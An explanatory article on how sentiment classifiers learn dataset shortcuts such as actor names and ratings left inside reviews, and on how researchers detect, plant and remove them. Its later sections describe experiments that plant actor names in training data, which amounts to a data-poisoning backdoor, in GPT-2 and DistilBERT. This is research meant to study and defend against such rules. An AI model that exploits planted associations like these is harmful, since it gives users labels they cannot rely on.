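# Dataset shortcuts in sentiment models: how name and keyword rules are found, tested and judged

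## What a shortcut in a sentiment model is

A sentiment classifier is a model that labels a text positive or negative, or in some versions neutral. Researchers have long built and tested such models on film reviews, because most reviewers also give a rating, which can serve as the correct label. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a simple classifier on short film-review extracts and looked at which words strongly influenced its decisions. *Enjoyable*, *masterpiece*, *animated* and *spielberg* pushed it towards "positive", while *boring*, *failure*, *heavy* and *seagal* pushed it towards "negative".

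*Enjoyable* and *boring* express opinions of a film. Steven Spielberg is a director whose films have mostly had good reviews, and Steven Seagal is an actor who works mainly in martial-arts films. Their names express no opinion, and a critic can pan a Spielberg film or praise a Seagal one. The classifier nonetheless gave *seagal* more weight than *failure*. It had learned a pattern in the dataset that would cause errors in a case Wang and Culotta describe, where Spielberg makes a bad film and the model marks negative reviews of it as positive because they contain his name. They call the link between his name and the label a spurious correlation, meaning that one would not expect the word, all else being equal, to help decide the label. Other researchers distinguish spurious from genuine correlations differently.

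### Three ways to build a classifier

The model behind that word list is a logistic regression, which amounts to a list of words with a number beside each. To classify a review, the model multiplies each word's number, its weight, by how often the word occurs, and adds up the results. Call the sum s. The probability that the review is positive is then

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The sum s is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative". When s = 0, "positive" and "negative" are equally likely. A word with a weight of 1.0 multiplies the odds of "positive" by e, about 2.7, each time it occurs.

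Suppose, with invented numbers, that *spielberg* has a weight of 1.2, *boring* has a weight of −1.0, and nothing else in a review affects the score. A review that contains both words once has a score of s = 0.2, or 55% positive, so the model labels it positive. Without the name, the same review is 27% positive and the model labels it negative. In general, a name with positive weight w that occurs once changes the label only when the rest of the review adds up to something between −w and 0, so a strongly negative review stays negative even with the name in it.

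Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them over many labelled examples to reduce a loss, a number that grows when the model gives the right label a low probability. Nothing in the loss refers to what words mean. If 18 of the 20 training reviews that mention an actor are positive, the odds among them are 9 to 1, and a model that could use only the name would learn to give those reviews log-odds of about 2.2. In practice, other words in those reviews account for part of the log-odds, so the name usually gets a smaller weight.

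A second kind of classifier is a fine-tuned language model, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT is a neural network that first learned to fill in missing words in a large amount of ordinary text. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled reviews, adjusting the network's millions of numbers until it produces sentiment labels. Such a model processes words in context, so it can treat "not good" differently from "good", which a plain word list can't. But the training still rewards using anything that predicts the label, including names, and there is no list of word weights to print, so finding out whether the model relies on *seagal* takes an experiment.

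Large language models, such as those behind chatbots, can label reviews without being trained on them. Someone writes an instruction, adds the review (sometimes after a few labeled examples) and takes the model's next word as the label. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of such models, tests them on film reviews this way, and their answers average one token (a word or part of a word). If such a model links a name to a verdict, it may have learned the link from the general text it was originally trained on rather than from the training half of a review collection.

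All three kinds are scored by their accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed labelled dataset with a training part and a test part. Accuracy is the share of test texts that a model labels correctly. If half the test texts are positive, guessing gets 50%.

### Where the labels come from

Three collections of film reviews recur in this research, and they differ in whose opinion the label records.

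The extracts behind the Spielberg list come from *Seeing stars* (Pang and Lee, 2005). Pang and Lee downloaded 10,662 snippets, mostly single sentences, from Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects critics' reviews and marks each one "fresh" or "rotten". They wanted a quick way to recognise positive sentences in longer reviews. To avoid labelling sentences by hand, they gave each snippet the label of the full review it came from. The labels depend on each critic's habits. Pang and Lee quote the website's explanation that 2.5 stars out of 4 always counts as negative for Roger Ebert, while 2 out of 5 can count as positive for the more lenient Eric Lurio. Wang and Culotta call these snippets "IMDB", which is easy to confuse with a much larger dataset of that name.

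A label inherited from a full review is wrong when the snippet misrepresents that review. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, give an example: "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine." Rotten Tomatoes marked it "fresh" because the full review gave the film 3 stars out of 5. In 2013 Socher and colleagues published a relabelled version of the same snippets, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They used a parser to break its 11,855 sentences into nested phrases, down to single words. Three paid online workers then rated each of the 215,154 distinct phrases on a slider from very negative to very positive.

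The treebank's labels therefore record how a reader takes the words, while the older labels recorded the writer's verdict on the film. They also separate sentences that would both be labelled "fresh": "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" averaged 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, and "Light, cute and forgettable" only 0.6. Researchers use the treebank with either five labels or two, and *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (2019) reports results on both versions. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017) describes a competition that year whose organisers got two labels by counting sentences below 0.4 as negative and those above 0.6 as positive, and discarding the middle, which puts "Light, cute and forgettable" right on the upper boundary.

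The larger dataset, IMDB, is named after the Internet Movie Database, where members of the public post reviews with a score from 1 to 10. *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* (Maas, Daly, Pham and colleagues, 2011) contains 50,000 labelled reviews, half for training and half for testing, with equal numbers of positive and negative ones. Reviews with a score of 7 or more count as positive, and those with 4 or less count as negative. The benchmark leaves out reviews scored 5 or 6, the lukewarm ones in which a stray name would most easily change a model's answer.

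Socher and colleagues restored the capital letters that an earlier version of the snippets had lost, partly because proper nouns are "ubiquitous" in film reviews. Pang and Lee had already found a suspicious name in 2005, in a separate set of longer reviews, all by one critic. They listed the frequent words that fell into a single rating class at least half the time. Most were words like "tedious" and "likeable", but "jennifer" marked the second-highest of four classes, and the reviews concerned "a wide variety of Jennifers". Spielberg's name could plausibly predict praise because he is a good director. The Jennifers shared only a first name, but it would still have helped a model trained on that critic's reviews to predict their ratings.

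### Shortcuts, and why the test set shares them

Most of this research starts from the definition in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). A shortcut is a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions, such as use in the real world. Only some of the rules a model could follow give right answers on the training data, and only some of those also work on new examples of the same kind. A shortcut works in both cases but fails on out-of-distribution data, meaning data that differ systematically from what the model trained on.

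In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a neural network learns to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these pictures correctly: use the shape, use the position, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller. People use the shape, but the network used the position, and it did no better than guessing when the shapes were moved around. It had no way to learn from the training pictures which rule was intended.

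An ordinary test set doesn't help distinguish the rules either, because it is usually made by shuffling one collection and setting part of it aside. Suppose the collection holds 40 reviews that mention a certain actor, and 36 of them are positive because he had a run of good films in the years it covers. If the collection is split in half at random, each half will contain about 20 of those reviews, about 18 of them positive. A model that learned from one half to treat the actor's name as positive will therefore be right about most of the reviews that mention him in the other half. A collection ten times the size, from the same site and years, would hold about 400 such reviews, about 360 of them positive, which would make the rule look even more reliable. Geirhos and colleagues make the same general point, that a dataset's size alone doesn't remove the opportunities for shortcuts.

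Maas and colleagues saw part of the problem when they built IMDB. They allowed at most 30 reviews of any one film and kept the films in the training half out of the test half, so that a model would gain little by memorising terms unique to a film. This deals with titles and most characters' names, but does much less about actors and directors, who work on many films. If one actor's films usually get bad reviews, some of those films can land in each half, and a rule that treats his name as a sign of a bad review then works on the test half too.

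Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical case with the same structure. A model detected pneumonia well in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate. A director's name can work like the metal token, because it identifies whose film is being reviewed and a model can then predict the review's sentiment from the average verdict on his films.

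Under this definition, whether a rule is a shortcut depends partly on the new data. Wang and Culotta class *animated* as spurious because the word isn't praise. But if animated films keep getting good reviews everywhere, the rule will keep working, and a test on new reviews won't expose it.

### A name in 20 reviews out of 1,000

A shortcut can stop working with little effect on a benchmark score. Suppose a test set has 1,000 reviews, of which 20 mention a certain actor and 18 of those are positive. A model labels every review that mentions him positive and is right on 90% of the other 980, so its overall accuracy is 90%. In 1,000 reviews from a later year, 20 again mention the actor, but his films have got worse and only 10 of the 20 are positive. The model's accuracy on those 20 falls from 90% to 50%, but if its accuracy on the rest is unchanged, its overall accuracy falls only to 89.2%.

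| | Benchmark test set | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 reviews that mention the actor | 18 right (90%) | 10 right (50%) |
| 980 other reviews | 882 right (90%) | 882 right (90%) |
| All 1,000 reviews | 900 right (90.0%) | 892 right (89.2%) |

The model now does no better than chance on the reviews that mention him, but its overall accuracy has fallen by only 0.8 points, which hardly anyone would notice. For a model that is right 90% of the time, accuracy on two random samples of 1,000 reviews from the same source would, more often than not, differ by at least that amount. So fresh data is not enough if the test produces only an overall accuracy figure.

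No one could have detected the shortcut from the benchmark either, because a model that ignored the name and judged these 20 reviews on their content, with the usual 90% success, would also have got 18 right. The two models' scores differ only in the new collection, where the model that ignores the name still gets about 18 right.

In both collections, the name-following model gets every positive review of the actor right and every negative one wrong. The benchmark had 2 of those negative reviews and the new collection has 10. The benchmark therefore already contained evidence against the rule, but in only 2 out of a thousand reviews. This is why Wang and Culotta separately score the texts in which a suspect word should mislead the model.

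The overall loss from a rule of this kind is the share of reviews it decides multiplied by its fall in accuracy, here 2% times 40 points, or 0.8 points. Ten such names, each deciding a separate set of reviews, would lower overall accuracy by 8 points, which people would notice. But a rule about an actor whose films are getting better gains accuracy in the new collection. Gains and losses can cancel, leaving the overall score unchanged even though the model now does badly on reviews that name several of these people. The example is also extreme because the name alone decides the label. In a logistic regression, the name would change the label only in close cases, so the loss would be smaller and harder to see.

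Counting only the reviews that mention the actor shows the failure. A fall from 18 right to 10 right out of 20 would happen by chance about once in seventy such comparisons, which is useful to a tester who already suspects that name. But Wang and Culotta's snippets yield 366 strongly weighted words, and a tester who checked them all this way, with similar counts, should expect a handful of gaps this large by chance alone.

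## Finding suspect words in the training data

A tester with no particular name in mind can start from the training data and count, for each word, how many of the texts containing it are positive. If half the texts in the collection are positive, a word with no link to the label should appear in about as many positive texts as negative ones. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical test based on this comparison, which accounts for both how often a word occurs and how lopsided its labels are.

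### Testing every word

Let n be the number of texts that contain the word, p̂ the share of them that are positive, and p0 the share expected by chance, which is 0.5 in a balanced collection. The test calculates

z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n).

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z expresses the observed deviation in those units. Suppose an actor's name appears in 60 reviews and 45 of them are positive. Then p̂ is 0.75, a typical chance deviation is √(0.25/60), or 0.0645, and z is about 3.9. If the tester had picked this name before looking at the data, that would be strong evidence of a link, because z falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 by chance only 5% of the time.

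If a tester checks 10,000 words without choosing any beforehand, about 500 will have z-scores beyond ±1.96 even if none is linked to the label. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerated error rate by the number of tests. Here that lowers the rate from 5% to 0.0005% and raises the z threshold to about 4.6. The actor's name, at 3.9, no longer reaches it. It would need 48 positive reviews out of 60, or the same 75% share in at least 84 reviews. Gardner and colleagues tolerated an error rate of 1%, looked for deviations in only one direction and corrected for 28,000 words, which gave a stricter threshold of about 5.

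Training applies no such correction. A model that used only the name would learn a weight of about 1.1 from the 60 reviews, even if the link is statistically uncertain.

The correction guards against accidental links, which are common in a large vocabulary. Of 10,000 unrelated words that each occur in 20 reviews, about 200 would have 15 or more positive ones by luck. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, derive a minimum for the expected number of such words. This minimum grows in proportion to the vocabulary and shrinks as the dataset gets larger. Their example is "definitely", which might by chance occur more often in positive reviews. A model can learn these accidents too, but they don't recur in the test half, so they already lower its accuracy there. The link between an actor and good reviews does recur,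 but when the name is rare, the statistical test can't distinguish it from an accident.

The test also flags many common words that tilt only slightly towards one label, because a word that occurs in 10,000 reviews passes the threshold of 4.6 with a positive share of only 52.3%. Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The words most strongly tied to "neither" were "for" and "to". Earlier researchers had often ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which in a balanced collection is equivalent to ranking them by p̂ alone. That puts a word found in only one review at the top of the list if the review is positive, so they had to add an arbitrary minimum count.

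More data from the same source makes a link between a word and a label easier to detect, but doesn't weaken it. In Gardner and colleagues' model of a biased collection, someone who draws a negative text containing a certain word discards it with probability r and draws another. The positive share among the texts with that word is then 1/(2 − r), which is 75% if r is two thirds, whatever the size of the collection. With ten times as many reviews, our actor's z would be over 12.

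The formula also treats each occurrence of a word as separate evidence, which is a problem for film reviews. Gardner and colleagues counted a word every time it appeared, even within one text. This matters little for short sentences, but a long review may mention its star five times. And IMDB allows up to 30 reviews of the same film, so the actor's 60 reviews could cover only two films. The tester would then have learned how people received those two films, and a z of 3.9 would greatly overstate the evidence about the actor's name.

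### Separating names from opinions

The test flags sentiment words such as *boring* as well as names such as *seagal*. Gardner and colleagues accept this because they regard every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious, but most researchers want a list that excludes words expressing praise or criticism.

Wang and Culotta tried to learn the distinction from human judgements. They started with the 366 words that their logistic regression weighted most strongly. For each sentence containing one of these words, they took up to five words on either side and used BERT to find the most similar context around a different word. Then they compared the two labels. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive snippet, while its closest match, "it's rare to see a movie that", came from a negative one, which suggests that *refreshing* affects the sentiment. "Smoothly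 under the direction of spielberg" matched "it works under the direction of kevin", and both snippets were positive, so the director's name doesn't seem to affect it.

Averaging these differences gives an estimate of a word's effect on the label. But good matches are often hard to find, so Wang and Culotta gave a second classifier both the average and other measurements, such as how similar the matched contexts were. They trained it on words that people had marked as spurious or genuine. Two annotators agreed on 96% of the words. The film snippets yielded 90 spurious words and 174 genuine ones.

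Wang and Culotta report AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen spurious word as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored 0.776 on the film snippets, and 0.741 when it was trained on words from Kindle book reviews instead, so a tester might not need to label new words for each dataset. It correctly ranked *spielberg*, *russian* and *cinema* as suspicious, but its rankings of *unique* and *ages* didn't match the annotators' labels. Many of its errors were on genuine words that were too rare to have good matches. This is a serious weakness for an audit of names, because most names are rare.

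In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), Wang, Yang and colleagues set out to find suspect words without using labelled words. They reasoned that *good* and *terrible* matter in reviews of anything, while *spielberg* matters only in reviews of films. After fine-tuning BERT on SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford treebank, they scored each word's importance by its attention, the weight BERT gives the word when it combines a sentence into a single summary. They then ran the same model on Yelp restaurant reviews and looked for words that were important in the film sentences but not in the restaurant reviews.

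This comparison also picks out opinion words that are useful mainly for one subject, such as *ambitious* as praise for a film or *delicious* as praise for a meal. So Wang and colleagues added a third step, replacing each suspect word with near-synonyms and measuring how much the model's accuracy changed. They assumed that a large change indicated a shortcut, because the meaning had stayed roughly the same. In one kitchen-product review, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned a negative prediction into a positive one.

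Three paid online workers checked each word on the list by reading it in sample sentences and saying whether it determined the sentiment. Precision is the share of flagged words that the workers said did not determine the sentiment. On SST-2, precision among the top 50 words was 2% after the first step, 4% after the comparison of datasets and 32% after the synonym swaps. Most of the gain there came from the swaps, but about two thirds of the final list was still wrong by the workers' standard. The swaps are also the hardest step to justify for names, because "Spielberg" has no synonym and putting in another director changes whose film the review is about.

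The second dataset is also hard to choose. A second set of film reviews from the same years would probably share the link between an actor and praise, so the comparison would not reveal it. Restaurant reviews won't share the link, but they also lack most of the words people use to praise and criticise films.

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, needed only one dataset to find suspect words. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words with similar lists are neighbours. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of *spielberg* in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, were mostly similar-looking words and surnames, such as *spiegel*, *rosenberg* and *goldberg*. After fine-tuning on SST-2, where 92% of the texts that mention Spielberg are positive, its neighbours included words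 of praise such as *exquisite*, *important*, *lasting* and *remarkable*.

Chew and colleagues measured this movement with a score. They take a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning, use a reference model to rate how positive each one is, and average the change. They first tried it on Amazon reviews filtered so that every text containing "movie" was negative. With a reference model trained on unfiltered reviews, "movie" scored 67.4, while "film", which the filtering did not target, scored 0.03. But with a natural dataset there is no unbiased model to use as a reference, so they used the model under investigation instead. Any false associations that model has learned can therefore distort the score.

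The precision figures below all come from human judgements of the flagged words.

| Method and dataset | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, film sentences (SST-2) | 40% | 35% | 32% |
| Wang and colleagues, restaurants (Yelp) | 60% | 50% | 56% |
| Wang and colleagues, kitchen products (Amazon) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chew and colleagues, film sentences (SST-2) | 60% | 50% | 53% |
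| Chew and colleagues, mixed products (Amazon) | 50% | 40% | 40% |

Chew and colleagues do better on film sentences, but they used a different language model and different annotators, and a difference of two words in a top ten doesn't mean much. The bigger problem is that precision here measures whether people think a word expresses an opinion, not whether the word would mislead the model on new reviews. For example, Chew and colleagues list "not" as a confirmed shortcut in SST-2. The annotators' verdict is understandable, because "not" by itself is neither praise nor blame, but a sentiment model that ignored the word would work poorly.

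Precision also doesn't show how many shortcuts a method missed, since nobody has a complete list for a natural dataset. Wang and colleagues could check this only on a different task, telling surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data that earlier researchers had skewed so that gender predicted the answer. Their method put 9 of 12 gendered words, such as "she" and "mr.", in its top 50. Those words are far more common than an actor's name is in a collection of reviews. The ten SST-2 shortcuts that Wang and colleagues list include *sitcom*, *recycled* and *longest*, and none is clearly a person's name.

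### Ratings left in the reviews

Counting single words can also miss an obvious pattern. Some IMDB reviewers write the score that determines the label in the review itself, as in "4/10" or "3 out of 10". A model can use this rating to predict the label correctly without using anything else the reviewer wrote about the film.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, came across these ratings when they paid people to reverse the verdict of IMDB reviews without making unnecessary changes. Changing the rating was one of eight common kinds of edit. One worker, for instance, changed 3 stars out of 10 to 8. These edits were evidence about how people write and edit reviews, but they didn't establish whether models used the ratings.

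In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) built a program that searches for small edits that reverse a model's answer. They applied it to a version of RoBERTa that classified 95.9% of IMDB's test reviews correctly. The edits showed that the model relied on ratings such as 4/10.

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, noticed the ratings after grouping reviews by the words that most influenced a BERT classifier's answers. In one group of negative reviews, the most influential words were almost all numbers, and positive reviews showed the same pattern with ratings from 7 to 10. The researchers then searched the whole collection with text patterns and found ratings in at least 12% of the reviews, or about 6,000 out of 50,000. These reviews were spread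 evenly over the training and test halves and over positive and negative reviews.

Counting single words would not have revealed that ratings such as "3/10" predict a review's label. Ebert and colleagues point out that "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews, so it correlates only weakly with the label. The same is true of "10", which appears in both "1/10" and "10/10". A tester could easily find the full ratings by counting short sequences of words, but would first have to think of doing so.

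These ratings probably add little to benchmark scores. If a model would otherwise be right on 90% of reviews, and ratings made it right on all of the 12% that contain one, its accuracy would rise by 1.2 points. The rule doesn't help with reviews that give no score. On a site where people rate films out of five, a model that had learned to treat a 4 as negative would get favourable reviews wrong.

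### Whether the model uses the word

A correlation in the training data doesn't show that a model uses it, because other words in the same reviews may leave a name with almost no weight. Ebert and colleagues give this as one reason to examine the model rather than rely on dataset statistics.

Gardner and colleagues checked whether words with a high z influenced models trained on the same data. They gave each model a single word on its own and compared the 50 words most strongly tied to a label with the 50 least tied to it. A model trained on SNLI gave the label an average probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the strongly tied words. On a much smaller dataset of the same kind, the difference was only 2 points. The correlations did affect the models, but Gardner and colleagues caution that a lone word is a very unnatural input and that a model may treat the word differently in a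 sentence.

The kitchen reviews show more clearly that a model may hardly need the words that look suspicious. Annotators judged all of the top 50 words that Wang and colleagues flagged in these reviews to be shortcuts, and many were brand names such as Pyrex and Cuisinart. Yet on test reviews containing such words, the model was right 99.15% of the time with the words in place and 99.21% of the time with them masked. Because it made so few errors either way, masking must have changed fewer than 2% of its answers.

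Wang and Culotta got a different result when they removed words from their classifier, starting with the most suspect. Its performance improved by up to 20% on film snippets where a spurious word pointed to the wrong label, and fell by about as much where the word pointed to the right one. That simple model did depend on the words, perhaps because a single sentence contains few other clues.

Ebert and colleagues tested more directly whether a model relies on the words that correlate with a label, using a model that detects abusive comments on Wikipedia. They took the ten words most strongly correlated with abuse in the training data and inserted them, one at a time, into 10,000 harmless comments. The model's probability of "abusive" rose by 31 percentage points on average, so correlation predicted well which words would sway the model. But the effect varied widely from word to word, with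 a standard deviation of 19 points. Ten words chosen for their influence on the model's predictions raised the probability by 41 points, with a standard deviation of only 8.

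## Planting actor names in reviews: how little data a false rule needs and how the model applies it

Because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in a natural collection of reviews, researchers sometimes plant a false rule. They change the training data so that a feature unrelated to the reviewer's opinion always appears with one label, train a model, and test it on reviews where the feature appears with the other label. They then know what the false rule is and how many training reviews contain it.

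Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in excerpts from IMDB reviews and fine-tuned GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on them. One name, the "good" actor, appeared only in positive reviews, and another, the "bad" actor, only in negative ones. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, later reused the program that makes this dataset. They explain that it finds actors already mentioned in the reviews and replaces some of their names with a planted one, so the planted name appears where a name would normally be. They also kept an original pairing, with Morgan Freeman as the good actor and Adam Sandler as the bad one.

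### What 72 reviews can teach

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* gives the usual share of reviews with a planted name as 0.3% in one place and 0.03% in another. Its count of 72 reviews out of 24,862 comes to 0.29%, so 0.3% must be correct.

After training, they tested the model on reviews with their original names. To mislead it, they then put the bad actor in the positive reviews and the good actor in the negative ones, and tested it again.

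| | Original name | Misleading name | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 84.1% | 54.3% | 29.8 points |
| Negative reviews | 69.9% | 33.4% | 36.5 points |
| Average | 77.0% | 43.9% | 33.1 points |

The figure at the bottom right is their main measure, the anti-correlated accuracy change. It is the accuracy on original reviews minus the accuracy with the misleading name, worked out separately for each label and then averaged:

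½ × [(84.1 − 54.3) + (69.9 − 33.4)] = ½ × (29.8 + 36.5) = 33.15.

Changing one name made the model misclassify two thirds of the negative reviews, which is worse than guessing. The model did better on the positive reviews, but its accuracy there was barely above 50%. If misleading names appeared in 0.3% of the reviews in a test set, they would lower the overall accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The loss in accuracy depends on how many reviews contain the planted names. It was 10.9 points with fewer than the usual number and 71.6 points with planted names in 1% of the data. If accuracy with the original names was still around 77% at that frequency, the model would classify only about one in twenty misleading reviews correctly, which means the name practically decides the label.

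A tester who counts words could still find a rule like this one. When every review with a certain name has the same label, the z-score that Gardner and colleagues use to flag suspicious words simplifies to √n, where n is the number of those reviews. A name in 36 reviews, half of the 72 planted, gets a z of 6, which is above even their strict threshold of about 5. If the frequency really had been 0.03%, only seven reviews would have been planted, and even a name in all seven would have had a z of 2.6, too low to stand out from thousands of accidental links between words and labels. The misplaced zero therefore matters, because the reported experiment doesn't show that a rule can do this much damage and still escape a word count.

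The researchers also varied the purity of the rule, meaning the share of a planted name's appearances that have its intended label. Higher purity should lead the model to give the name more weight. A model that could use only the name would learn log-odds of about 1.7 if the name matched its label 85% of the time. If the name always matched, the weight would keep growing until training stopped, because a larger weight always reduces the loss a little further. Real names are rarely this reliable, so the perfectly consistent names in this experiment give the model an unusually strong signal.

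### From the name to the label

GPT-2 splits a text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one, which its layers update in turn. Within each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from later to earlier. Only the last token's list can therefore contain information from the whole review, and information about an actor's name must reach that token to affect the label.

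Eshuijs and colleagues found that this happens in two stages. First, the early layers enrich the name by adding information to the lists of numbers at its position. The model has to do this somewhere, because a name usually takes up several tokens, and neither "Adam" nor "Sandler" alone identifies the actor. Later, a few attention heads pick up the enriched name and push the model's output towards the label that went with it in training. The researchers call this a premature decision because these heads act before the model has processed the complete review.

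To find the heads, they used path patching, a method for measuring how much of an effect travels along a particular route through a network. It works roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on a review with its original name and store what every component produces.
2. Run it again with the planted name, and store those values too.
3. Repeat the first run, but give one head the output it had in the second. Let this change reach only the part of the network under study, and hold all other routes at their original values.
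4. See how far the model's answer moves towards the one it gave for the planted name.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review has log-odds of 0.8 with its original name and −1.2 with the bad actor's name, so the name has an effect of 2.0. If patching a handful of heads moves the log-odds from 0.8 to −0.4, those heads reproduce 1.2 of the 2.0, or 60% of the effect. The heads that Eshuijs and colleagues identified reproduced 57% of the effect in one case and 69% in the other. That is a large share for a few components, but other routes account for the remaining 43% and 31%.

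Patching is better evidence than looking at which words a head attends to. A head can attend to a name without affecting the label, whereas patching changes the head's output and measures the effect on the label.

The researchers then switched off the heads they had found, and the loss from misleading names fell from 30 points to 6. This is a stronger result than the patching figures suggested, since the routes that patching didn't account for could have kept much of the rule working. But the removal had side effects, because every review passes through the same heads, whether or not it mentions a planted actor, and switching one off also removes whatever else it contributed. The heads that matter most also vary between training runs, so a list from one model can't simply be applied to another trained on the same reviews. Patching also needs a pair of reviews that differ in the suspect name,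 so someone must already suspect that name. Eshuijs and colleagues built an attribution method on these heads partly to get around that requirement.

It is unclear how far these findings extend beyond this set-up. GPT-2 is small and old, and the researchers planted one name for each label. A natural collection of reviews has hundreds of actors and directors, most of whom appear only modestly more often with one label than the other. The same few heads might carry the influence of all these names to the output, and removing those heads might then deal with many shortcuts at once. But each name might equally rely on different heads, or the weaker associations might be spread across so many heads that no small group accounts for them.

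### The same names in a frozen model

Grunenwald and colleagues recently reused the dataset with an older model, DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT from 2019. They froze it so that training couldn't change how it represents words. DistilBERT represents each token as 768 numbers, which they averaged over the whole review, and they trained only a single layer on those averages. This amounts to a logistic regression with 768 inputs in place of a list of words.

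They planted names in 5% of the reviews, far more than Eshuijs and colleagues did. The model correctly classified 75.9% of reviews with no planted name, 87.0% of those with the helpful actor and 57.4% of those with the misleading one. On the same measure as before, it lost 18.6 points. The loss was 16.0 points with names in 10% of the reviews and 29.1 points with names in 25%.

So a false rule about names affects a second model, but much less strongly. GPT-2 lost 71.6 points with names in 1% of its data, while the frozen model lost less than half as much with names in 25%. There are at least three possible reasons. A name makes up a few tokens out of as many as 512, so averaging dilutes it, whereas an attention head can pick it out. A frozen model also can't adjust how its early layers enrich the name to suit the rule. And Grunenwald and colleagues used a less consistent rule, in which the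 planted actor agreed with the label every time in half of the training data but only 85% of the time in the other half. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, and neither study tested a model from 2025 or 2026.

In both GPT-2 and the frozen model, the good actor did more damage in negative reviews than the bad actor did in positive ones, by 36.5 points to 29.8 in GPT-2 and by 22.1 to 15.1 in the frozen model. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT may have had unequal associations with the two names before any training on reviews. If so, the planted rule doesn't explain the whole effect, because the model already had part of its association with Morgan Freeman.

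They made the rule weaker in half of the data because they wanted to test a training method, invariant risk minimisation, that looks for links which differ between groups of texts. Ordinary training pools the groups and minimises the total loss. The new method keeps them apart and minimises

Σ [ R + λ × (dR/dw)² ],

where the sum runs over the groups, R is the loss in a group, w is a number that multiplies all of the model's scores, and the slope dR/dw is taken at w = 1. If the slope isn't zero, the scores are too timid or too bold for that group, and the model pays a penalty whose size depends on λ. A name that is always right in one group and right 85% of the time in the other deserves a large weight in the first and a smaller one in the second. No single weight suits both, so the cheapest solution is to rely on the name less. A word such as *boring* can keep its weight if it is equally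 reliable in both groups.

The table below shows the results with names planted in 5% of the reviews. The accuracy column pools reviews with no planted name, a helpful name or a misleading name. The other columns show the points lost when the name is misleading.

| Penalty λ | Pooled accuracy | Negative reviews | Positive reviews | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
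| 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 |

A mild penalty reduced the loss without lowering accuracy, but stronger penalties made the model worse overall. With λ at 100, its accuracy on reviews with no planted name fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

The last row also shows a weakness in the measure. The average loss of 4.9 points looks like the best result in the table because two opposite effects partly cancel. The model still lost 14.8 points on negative reviews, more than with λ at 75, but it had become better at recognising positive reviews when they mentioned Adam Sandler. Anyone who uses this measure to judge a repair should report both labels separately.

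The method also needs groups of texts that differ in how reliable the rule is. Grunenwald and colleagues arranged these groups by hand. Reviews from different years or websites might work instead, but they note that earlier tests with naturally occurring groups found little consistent benefit.

### Adjectives, styles and subjects

Researchers have also planted rules based on adjectives. In *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022) chose IMDB reviews that contained either adjectives such as "good" and "great" or ones such as "bad" and "awful", but not both, and labelled them by the adjective. As they raised the share of training reviews that fit this rule, a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on the data got worse at classifying reviews that didn't fit it.

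The rule that a review containing "great" is positive is closer to the truth than a rule about actors, since "great" is usually praise. It fails when a reviewer calls the cast great and the film a waste of their talent. A model that had learned this rule would look sensible to someone who read a list of its most important words.

Bansal and colleagues also looked for signs of the rule inside the network. They recorded how strongly each neuron in DistilBERT responded to a set of reviews. In models that had learned more of the rule, a typical neuron's response varied less from one review to the next, and pairs of neurons duplicated each other more. This seems reasonable, because sorting reviews by a few adjectives takes less variety than assessing their meaning. The method needs no specially made test reviews or labels, but it only ranks models against each other, and a low score doesn't identify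 which word the rule relies on.

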